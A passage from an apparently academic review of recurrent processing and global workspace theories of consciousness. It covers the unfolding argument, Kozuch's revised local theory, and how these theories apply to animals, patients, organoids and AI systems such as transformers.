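Dehaene's test separates the theories better. He holds that a person who attends to a sound cannot perceive a separate, competing sight at the same moment, unless the brain combines them into one percept. Under Lamme's theory, loops in auditory and visual cortex can produce two experiences in parallel. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues suggest studying people born without a corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, because they might have two experiences at once. It is difficult to show that two experiences occur together rather than in quick alternation. Even a positive result might not refute every workspace theory, since Baars and colleagues allow a conscious moment to hold up to four unrelated items.

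No experiment could find an experience without any access, because any evidence of the experience would require some access. But a more specific version of the two-condition proposal, in which the fronto-central signal reflects the necessary kind of access, can be tested. It predicts that people never clearly see something without that signal. A surprise memory test could show that people had seen pictures during a no-report task, and sensitive recordings could show whether the signal was missing. If it was, Mudrik and colleagues would have to give up this signal as the sign of access, though they could still look for a different one.

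Baars and colleagues blur the boundary between local and global theories. They describe the workspace as a function that different areas can perform at different times, rather than as a fixed place. A single star on a dark night might produce a broadcast from V1 and the connected part of the thalamus. The feeling that a word is on the tip of your tongue might begin in the frontal lobes. In many cases, the area where a broadcast starts determines what the experience is like, and the receiving areas then send back signals that strengthen the source. Baars and colleagues even allow that a conscious event could stay local for a tenth of a second or less before it develops fully.

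Baars's version fits the first Cogitate experiment better than Dehaene's does. Dehaene said in the debate that prefrontal neurons should encode a conscious content in as much detail as the person experiences, but Cogitate could not find information about a face's orientation there. On Baars's account, the details can stay in visual cortex while each receiving area interprets the signal in its own way. But his account is also harder to refute. It allows a broadcast to start anywhere and reach different areas each time, so a missing signal in any one area is only weak evidence against it. The best test is the direction of the signals. Whenever people have the experience, signals should spread from the area that handles the content before they return to it. A local theorist can accept that this usually happens but deny that the experience requires it.

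The fifth view is that there may not be one answer for all experiences. The evidence cited for it includes a brain-imaging study of ambiguous pictures, such as the Necker cube, a drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Researchers could decode what people saw from early visual cortex whether or not the picture was ambiguous, but from the lower parts of prefrontal cortex only when it was ambiguous. In another study, monkeys looked at partly hidden shapes. Neurons in V4 distinguished the shapes less well as more of each shape was hidden, while prefrontal neurons did best when a moderate amount was hidden. Prefrontal activity peaked at 150 to 180 milliseconds. V4 activity then peaked for a second time, and distinguished the shapes better than it had at its first peak.

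Timing can vary as well. When people need prior knowledge to recognise a degraded black-and-white picture, they take about 800 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 300 for a clear picture. The loops between distant brain areas involved in this recognition develop over 300 to 500 milliseconds. So recognising a difficult picture may require a late, widespread signal even if seeing a clear one does not.

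These findings do not prove that the basis of experience changes. The prefrontal neurons might only help visual cortex settle on an interpretation, which would make their activity a prerequisite for the experience rather than part of its basis. People see the patches in a degraded picture before they recognise what it shows, so the late activity may reflect recognition.

But they do suggest that the second stage may be a response to weak input, which the brain would not need for a plainly visible face or a loud sound. Sergent used sounds close to the threshold of hearing, and Cohen used very brief faces followed by masks. The video game comes closer to ordinary seeing because its pictures lasted half a second, although the players were busy with something else. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing faint and clear stimuli in the same people, without asking for reports. If the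 fronto-central signal disappeared when people saw the clear stimuli, it would be very hard to maintain that every experience needs a second stage of that kind.

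## 2018 to 2026: which recurrent loops count, in brains and in machines

Recurrent loops occur throughout the nervous system, including in circuits that nobody associates with experience. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) give the knee-jerk reflex as an example in *The Unfolding Argument*. A tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle, which excites a sensory neuron. This neuron excites a motor neuron in the spinal cord, the muscle contracts, and the contraction changes what the sensory neuron signals. All of this happens unconsciously. If any recurrent loop were enough for experience, the spinal cord should have experiences of its own.

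Lamme's theory is less permissive, because it concerns loops in sensory cortex and assumes normal background conditions, such as being awake. But a similar problem arises within sensory cortex. In the computer model of auditory awareness, for example, even missed tones evoked an input that looked like feedback. Local theorists therefore have to say which loops matter, and should preferably explain why.

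Lamme (2018), in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, lists panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature, and a possible "missing ingredient" among the problems that theories must deal with. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, argues that the key to conscious seeing is perceptual organisation, which includes grouping features and separating figures from their background. Reflex loops do not perform this kind of organisation. Lamme thinks the brain can extract features and recognise categories even when a stimulus is invisible, but organises a scene only when the stimulus is visible or merely unattended.

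Lamme's answer gives a reason to treat loops in visual cortex differently from loops in the spinal cord. But some evidence suggests that the brain can separate figure from ground without feedback. His answer also shifts the explanation from the loops to what they accomplish. If perceptual organisation is what matters, a circuit that organised a scene without loops should support consciousness just as well.

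### Kozuch's revised theory

In *A new low*, the philosopher Kozuch states the local theory precisely, compares it with the evidence critics have used against it, and revises it where necessary. He begins with the claim that a visual content is conscious if and only if loops between V1 and a higher visual area represent it. For motion, the higher area would be V5.

He makes three changes to the theory before turning to the critics. He limits it to simple contents such as brightness, colour, shape and motion, because recognising something as a dog probably depends on loops that do not include V1. He replaces "V1" with "early visual areas", because V2 may be necessary too. When researchers damaged V2 in primates but spared V1's other connections, the animals could still perceive brightness but not more complex properties of shape. He also requires the loops to represent the content "in the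 right way", which leaves room for conditions not yet discovered.

Critics point to brain scans in which visual cortex responds to stimuli that people do not see. Kozuch replies that these responses are much weaker than responses to visible stimuli. In one study by Dehaene's group, masked words produced 19% as much activity as visible words in the visual areas beyond V1, and 9% as much in the fusiform cortex. Kozuch infers that the masked words probably never set up recurrent loops. This inference is plausible but indirect, since weak loops could also produce weak activity. It also does not explain Scholte's unnoticed squares, which did evoke recurrent interactions.

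Kozuch changes the theory to fit evidence from brain damage. The blindsight patient GY saw no phosphenes when researchers stimulated only his damaged hemisphere. But in a later experiment he saw a moving phosphene in his blind field when they stimulated V5 in both hemispheres, starting with the damaged one. Other patients experience an after-image of the half of a figure that falls in their blind field if the other half falls where they can see. Kozuch concludes that V1 is usually needed to set up the loops, but that V5 can sometimes form them with V2, the thalamus or V5 in the other hemisphere.

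This revision suggests possible loops for GY's experiences and leads to a new prediction. Pascual-Leone and Walsh abolished a moving phosphene by disrupting V1 shortly after stimulating V5. If V5 in the opposite hemisphere can substitute for V1, stimulating that area as well might bring the phosphene back.

Another objection, from Michel and Doerig, concerns stimuli that merge in perception. In one experiment they cite, people saw two small figures in the same place, each for 30 milliseconds. Each figure had two vertical lines, one above the other, with the lower line shifted slightly to the left in one figure and to the right in the other. People saw a single figure whose lines were almost aligned. A magnetic pulse as late as 370 milliseconds after the display began could still affect which way the lines seemed shifted. Michel and Doerig conclude that recurrent loops represented both figures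 throughout that time, although people experienced neither separately.

Kozuch replies that the conflicting figures probably suppressed each other, so neither representation had time to settle. He adds two conditions to the theory. Information must be actionable, meaning that other parts of the cognitive system can use it as a sign that something is present. It must also be stable, meaning that it stays actionable despite interference, such as another stimulus or a magnetic pulse. His revised theory consists of three claims:

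- A simple visual content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it stably, actionably and in the right way.
- Loops between early and mid-level visual areas are sufficient for such an experience.
- These loops are also what normally produces it, with exceptions only when something else helps loops to form.

The stability condition could easily become circular. If the only evidence that a representation was unstable is that a later event changed what people saw, defenders of the theory can dismiss any unconscious loop as unstable. Kozuch therefore suggests looking for independent signs of stability, such as synchrony, stronger communication between areas, or neurons settling into a self-sustaining state, which is close to local ignition. Synchrony looks less promising, because the first Cogitate experiment found none that lasted as long as the experience.

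The requirement that information be actionable brings the theory closer to its rivals. Lamme has to say that Cohen and Dennett's isolated colour area produces an experience of red. Kozuch can deny this, because no other part of the brain can use the area's information. Like Mudrik and colleagues, he holds that consciousness depends partly on what other systems could do with the content.

Kozuch also has not fully answered the objection that recurrence is everywhere. His main claim no longer restricts the loops to visual cortex, and he allows that loops involving the prefrontal cortex might produce experiences of their own, such as a sense of how reliable a perception is. He admits that if suitable loops run in many areas at once, the theory may imply that we experience more than we seem to.

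### Replacing a loop with a chain

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog also argued that no behavioural experiment could show that recurrence matters for consciousness, because a feedforward system can always behave the same way. A loop of two units, A and B, illustrates this "unfolding argument".

At each step, A switches on if it receives an input or if B was on at the previous step. B switches on whenever A does. Writing x for the input and t for the step:

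Aₜ = xₜ or Bₜ₋₁

Bₜ = Aₜ

If both units start off and a flash arrives at step 1, A switches B on, B switches A on again at the next step, and B stays on. The loop therefore holds the flash after it has gone. Over three steps, a chain of six units can do the same:

| Step | Units in the chain | Output after a flash at step 1 | Output after a flash at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ = x₁, B₁ = A₁ | On | Off |
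| 2 | A₂ = x₂ or B₁, B₂ = A₂ | On | On |
| 3 | A₃ = x₃ or B₂, B₃ = A₃ | On | On |

Each unit in the chain sends signals only to later units. Yet the chain's output matches the loop's for all eight possible sequences of flashes and blanks, so someone who could see only the inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. The loop can hold the flash indefinitely, whereas the chain needs two more units for every extra step. But every experiment ends after a finite time, so a long enough chain can match the loop in any experiment.

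*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) notes that the conversion also works in the other direction, so a recurrent system can reproduce the behaviour of a feedforward one. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn these facts into an argument with four premises:

1. Consciousness science relies on physical measurements based on what people report.
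2. For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

"The Unfolding Argument" (2019) concludes that a theory that identifies consciousness with recurrence is either false or unscientific. If the theory's supporters accept that a feedforward system with the same input-output behavior as a recurrent one can be conscious, recurrence is not necessary. If they deny it, no experiment can show that they are right.

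Their main example is a feedforward implant that replaces the recurrent circuits a person uses to process sound. It receives the same signals as the original circuits and sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says she enjoys the sound of rain, but according to Lamme's theory, she no longer hears anything. The implant is the reverse of Cohen and Dennett's colour area, because it has the normal influence on the rest of the brain but no loops.

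Doerig and colleagues think global workspace theory escapes their argument because a feedforward system can also broadcast. A chain of layers could copy a content forward while other systems read it from each layer. But they say the argument would apply to any version of the theory in which recurrence itself is essential. In the usual neural version, ignition depends on feedback, so supporters of that version have to say whether feedback matters in its own right or only as the brain's way of broadcasting.

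### Can evidence from the brain answer the argument?

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues object that researchers should not have to ignore what happens inside the brain. They propose disrupting people's recurrent processing with magnetic pulses to see whether their experience changes. People's reports provide the evidence about experience, so the test does not assume that recurrence is conscious.

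A critic can answer that researchers should replace the loops with equivalent feedforward circuits instead of disrupting them. *When philosophical nuance matters* accepts that researchers could not use the pulse test on a robot without loops. It therefore limits the conclusion to human consciousness until there is good reason to extend it.

Usher and colleagues are right that such a test could show that human experience needs recurrence. But disrupting a loop also disrupts whatever the loop does. If people stop seeing a figure when a pulse blocks feedback to V1, the cause could be the loss of the loop itself or the loss of its grouping of the lines. A feedforward replacement that still grouped the lines would separate these explanations, but by design the person's reports would stay the same. The unfolding argument is therefore more convincing as an argument about machines and imaginary implants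 than as a reason to stop testing Lamme's theory in people.

Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument would rule out too much. They use Block's example of a machine that answers questions by looking up replies in an enormous list. It could behave like an intelligent person without reasoning as a person does. If researchers could use only behaviour as evidence, they could not tell a system with a workspace from such a machine, and global workspace theory would be untestable too. Usher and colleagues cite Kleiner (2020), who reached a similar conclusion.

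Herzog, Schurger and Doerig reply that if we define the workspace by its function, the list has a workspace too. Their reply saves workspace theory only by making it a theory about behaviour. Most workspace theorists think it matters whether specialised systems inside the brain actually share information, and they use brain recordings to find out. If they may appeal to what happens inside the brain, Lamme may also do so.

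Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also argue, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, that theories of this kind leave consciousness with no causal power. They think that if a system without experience can give the same reports, we can no longer trust reports of experience, including those the theories rely on. But if a different mechanism can produce the same reports, it does not follow that ours has no effect. Some clocks run on batteries, but in a clock driven by a spring, the spring still moves the hands. If human experience consists of recurrent activity, it can cause human reports.

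Brains may be recurrent because recurrence is efficient. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that feedforward systems usually need many more neurons to do the same job, so loops help a brain fit inside a skull. They conclude that recurrence could be a good sign of consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself. This gives local theorists some reason to look for similar loops in other animals, which face similar limits on space and energy, but little reason to look for them in machines that can use many more units.

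### One subject or many

If colour, motion and sound each have their own conscious loops, a local theory also has to explain why one person experiences all three. According to *Behavior in Oblivion*, Zeki holds that micro-consciousnesses together make up the visual image. But experiences can occur at the same time without belonging to the same subject, as when one person sees a flash while another hears a bang.

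*Scaling up from sentience* (2025) compares two views of how total experience arises. The more common view is that large-scale activity combines information from across the brain into a unified experience. The alternative is that separate modules each produce a conscious sensation, and the total experience is the sum of these sensations. Most of the combining of information would then happen unconsciously.

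The paper develops the modular view because that view makes the evolution of consciousness easier to explain. An early animal might have had a single faint sensation, and its descendants could have gained others by adding modules. Natural selection could also have adjusted the strength of each module's signal over generations, so that one sensation did not overwhelm the rest. The brain would not need to work out that balance at every moment, just as the body does not need to work out at every step which movements its skeleton allows.

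This could explain why the parts of an experience fit together so well. It does not explain why they belong to one subject, since evolution could also have balanced the experiences of several subjects within one brain. The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain a related problem, how a local signal comes to seem pervasive and global. It also considers the idea that small "hotspots" below the cortex produce sensations of pleasure, but notes that this would not show where the brain responds to them.

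A local theorist could say that loops form one experience when they share neurons. Loops from V1 to the colour area and from V1 to the motion area would then produce a single experience of a red ball flying past. But the sound of the ball hitting a wall would belong to a separate experience, because the loops in auditory cortex do not include V1. If an indirect connection were enough to join loops, almost all the loops in the cortex would form one experience, and it would be unclear why the theory still counts as local.

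In integrated information theory, as Doerig and colleagues explain, the part of the system with the highest integrated information determines what the system experiences. Lamme allows several integrated groups to be conscious at once, so his account of the unnoticed squares leaves two possibilities. Either the person experienced the squares without being able to report them, or a group of neurons in her visual cortex had an experience that was not hers. Lamme needs the first to be true, but we cannot tell from the loops alone which is.

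Global workspace theory has a simpler explanation of what unites the contents a person can use together, which is that the same broadcast makes them available to the same systems. A local theorist can accept that this explains why a person can talk about the ball's colour and sound in one sentence, but still has to explain what unites contents that never reach the workspace. Without such an explanation, it is unclear how many subjects a local theory implies that a brain contains.

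### Animals, patients and organoids

The choice of theory matters most when no report is possible. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* gives a reason to doubt that scientists can test Lamme's theory: without reports, the only evidence that someone is conscious is the recurrence. Lamme proposes extending the theory from clear cases to new ones, but this helps only if the new case is similar enough to the clear ones.

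The table shows what three criteria imply:

| Case | Any recurrent loop is enough | Loops must form stable, usable representations | The brain must broadcast through frontal and parietal hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with loops in its visual areas but no prefrontal cortex like ours | Conscious | Conscious if other systems can use the representations | Probably not conscious |
| Patient with loops in sensory cortex but no working long-range connections | Conscious | Uncertain | Not conscious |
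| Brain organoid with recurrent activity | Conscious | Not conscious unless the activity represents something | Not conscious |

Kozuch points out that few animals have prefrontal areas that resemble ours in anatomy or function. If visual experience requires human-like prefrontal areas, many animals may lack it. On a local theory, they need only the right loops in their visual systems. A broader workspace theory, such as that of Baars and colleagues, need not exclude these animals either, because other parts of their brains might do the broadcasting.

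Even a local theory's implications for mice depend heavily on anatomy. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* claims that mice have no counterparts to the higher visual areas that Lamme's loops require. But feedback recorded in mouse V1 suggests that mice have at least one loop of roughly the right kind. The recordings do not show that this loop organises a scene the way loops in monkeys seem to.

The two approaches could also disagree about how to treat unresponsive patients. Suppose a patient's visual cortex still separates figures from their background, but injury has cut its connections to the frontal and parietal lobes. A workspace theorist would conclude that she does not see the figures. Lamme could conclude that she does, provided the background conditions for consciousness still hold. The injury may have disrupted those conditions too, so finding a recurrent loop would not settle whether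 she sees the figures.

Doerig and colleagues note that the stronger V1 response to a figure disappears under anaesthesia as well as under masking, which is some reason to take such a loop seriously. But the loop would be difficult to measure in a patient, because researchers cannot compute the usual awareness negativity for someone who never reports anything. They would have to compare figures with plain backgrounds instead, and the result might reflect unconscious grouping.

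Brain organoids are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* summarises Lamme's theory as the claim that recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Taken literally, this would make an organoid conscious as soon as its neurons formed an active loop. But Lamme's claim concerns sensory systems under normal conditions, and an organoid without senses has no scene to organise. Kozuch's conditions also make consciousness unlikely, because they require the activity to represent something and to be usable by other parts of a cognitive system. An organoid connected to a light sensor and a device it could control would be harder to judge.

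### Two indicators for AI systems

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of features that might indicate consciousness in an AI system, based on several scientific theories. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, reproduces the list. Two of the features come from recurrent processing theory:

- RPT-1 is that the system's input modules, the parts that process incoming information, use algorithmic recurrence.
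- RPT-2 is that these modules produce organised, integrated perceptual representations.

Algorithmic recurrence concerns the procedure a system follows rather than its physical wiring. The distinction matters because physical loops are common in computers. A standard type of memory cell holds a bit with two components that each keep the other in its current state, much like A and B in the earlier loop. If physical recurrence were enough for consciousness, nearly every computer would be conscious, whatever program it was running.

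But it is not always clear whether a procedure is recurrent. The six-unit chain has no physical loop, yet it applies the same rule three times, each time to the previous result, so it can be read either as using algorithmic recurrence or as not using it. Usher and colleagues object more generally that the algorithmic level is not well defined.

Most large language models are transformers, which pass signals through their layers once, from first to last, when they process a piece of text. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) therefore describes these models as almost entirely feedforward, and says they have the wrong architecture for consciousness if theories that require recurrence are right. It replies that some kinds of consciousness may not need memory or recurrence, and that recurrent language models also exist.

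A transformer has another kind of loop when it writes. It chooses a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to choose the next one. This is more like a person rereading her notes than like feedback from V5 to V1. In visual cortex, higher areas change how lower areas respond to the same picture, whereas in a standard transformer, later layers influence earlier ones only through the words already written. It is therefore doubtful that this loop satisfies RPT-1.

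A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it satisfies RPT-1 more clearly if it processes the system's inputs this way. Recurrence alone does not satisfy RPT-2. A program that only labels a photograph "cat" may extract features and recognise a category, which Lamme thinks the brain can do unconsciously. A better candidate for RPT-2 would represent where the cat is, which edges belong to it and what lies behind it. A feedforward network might also do this, and it would then satisfy RPT-2 without satisfying RPT-1.

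Such a network is a practical version of the unfolding argument. Doerig and colleagues give the similar example of Atari games, at which both feedforward and recurrent networks have outperformed people. A local theorist who thinks perceptual organisation is what matters should accept a feedforward network that achieves it, while one who thinks the loops themselves matter should reject it, even if its outputs are the same as a recurrent network's.

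A system can fare differently under global workspace theory than under RPT. Butlin and colleagues' indicators for global workspace theory include specialised modules that can work in parallel, a limited-capacity workspace, and the broadcast of its contents to all the modules. A recurrent vision system that organised a scene but didn't pass its results to other modules could satisfy both RPT indicators without having a workspace. Feedforward modules that shared information through a small workspace could satisfy much of the workspace list while failing RPT-1.

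Butlin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no AI systems of the time were conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building ones that satisfied their indicators. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that this work and a further assessment by Butlin and others in 2025 both assume computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues try to avoid this assumption in their own framework, which considers evidence at five levels: a system's behaviour, computations, causal structure, organisation as a living thing and relation to its environment.

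A user of the framework decides how likely each level is to be the one that matters, and how well a system does at that level. Depending on these choices, the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

An invented example shows why the range can be so wide. Suppose a model scores 0.6 for its computations and 0.02 for its causal structure. Someone who weights the two levels equally gets an overall probability of 0.31. Putting 90% of the weight on computations gives about 0.54, and putting 90% on causal structure gives about 0.08. Lamme's theory could belong at either level, depending on whether he means that the brain's procedure has to be recurrent or that its physical connections do.

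The question of how many subjects there are arises again with language models. Chandaria and colleagues describe an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about what a person is talking to when she talks to a language model. It might be the model itself, the hardware running it, a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that persists across conversations. A theory that locates consciousness in loops would have to find loops in one of these before it could count subjects.

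McClelland doubts that any of these assessments can justify a verdict on a future AI system, even one that satisfied every indicator on the list. We cannot tell from evidence about brains whether a mechanism, be it local recurrence or a workspace, produces consciousness by itself or only as part of a living organism. Experiments that blocked feedback in people might show that human vision needs it, but not that the same kind of loop is enough for consciousness in a computer. McClelland is more confident about current systems, and thinks agnosticism about them would be unnecessarily cautious.
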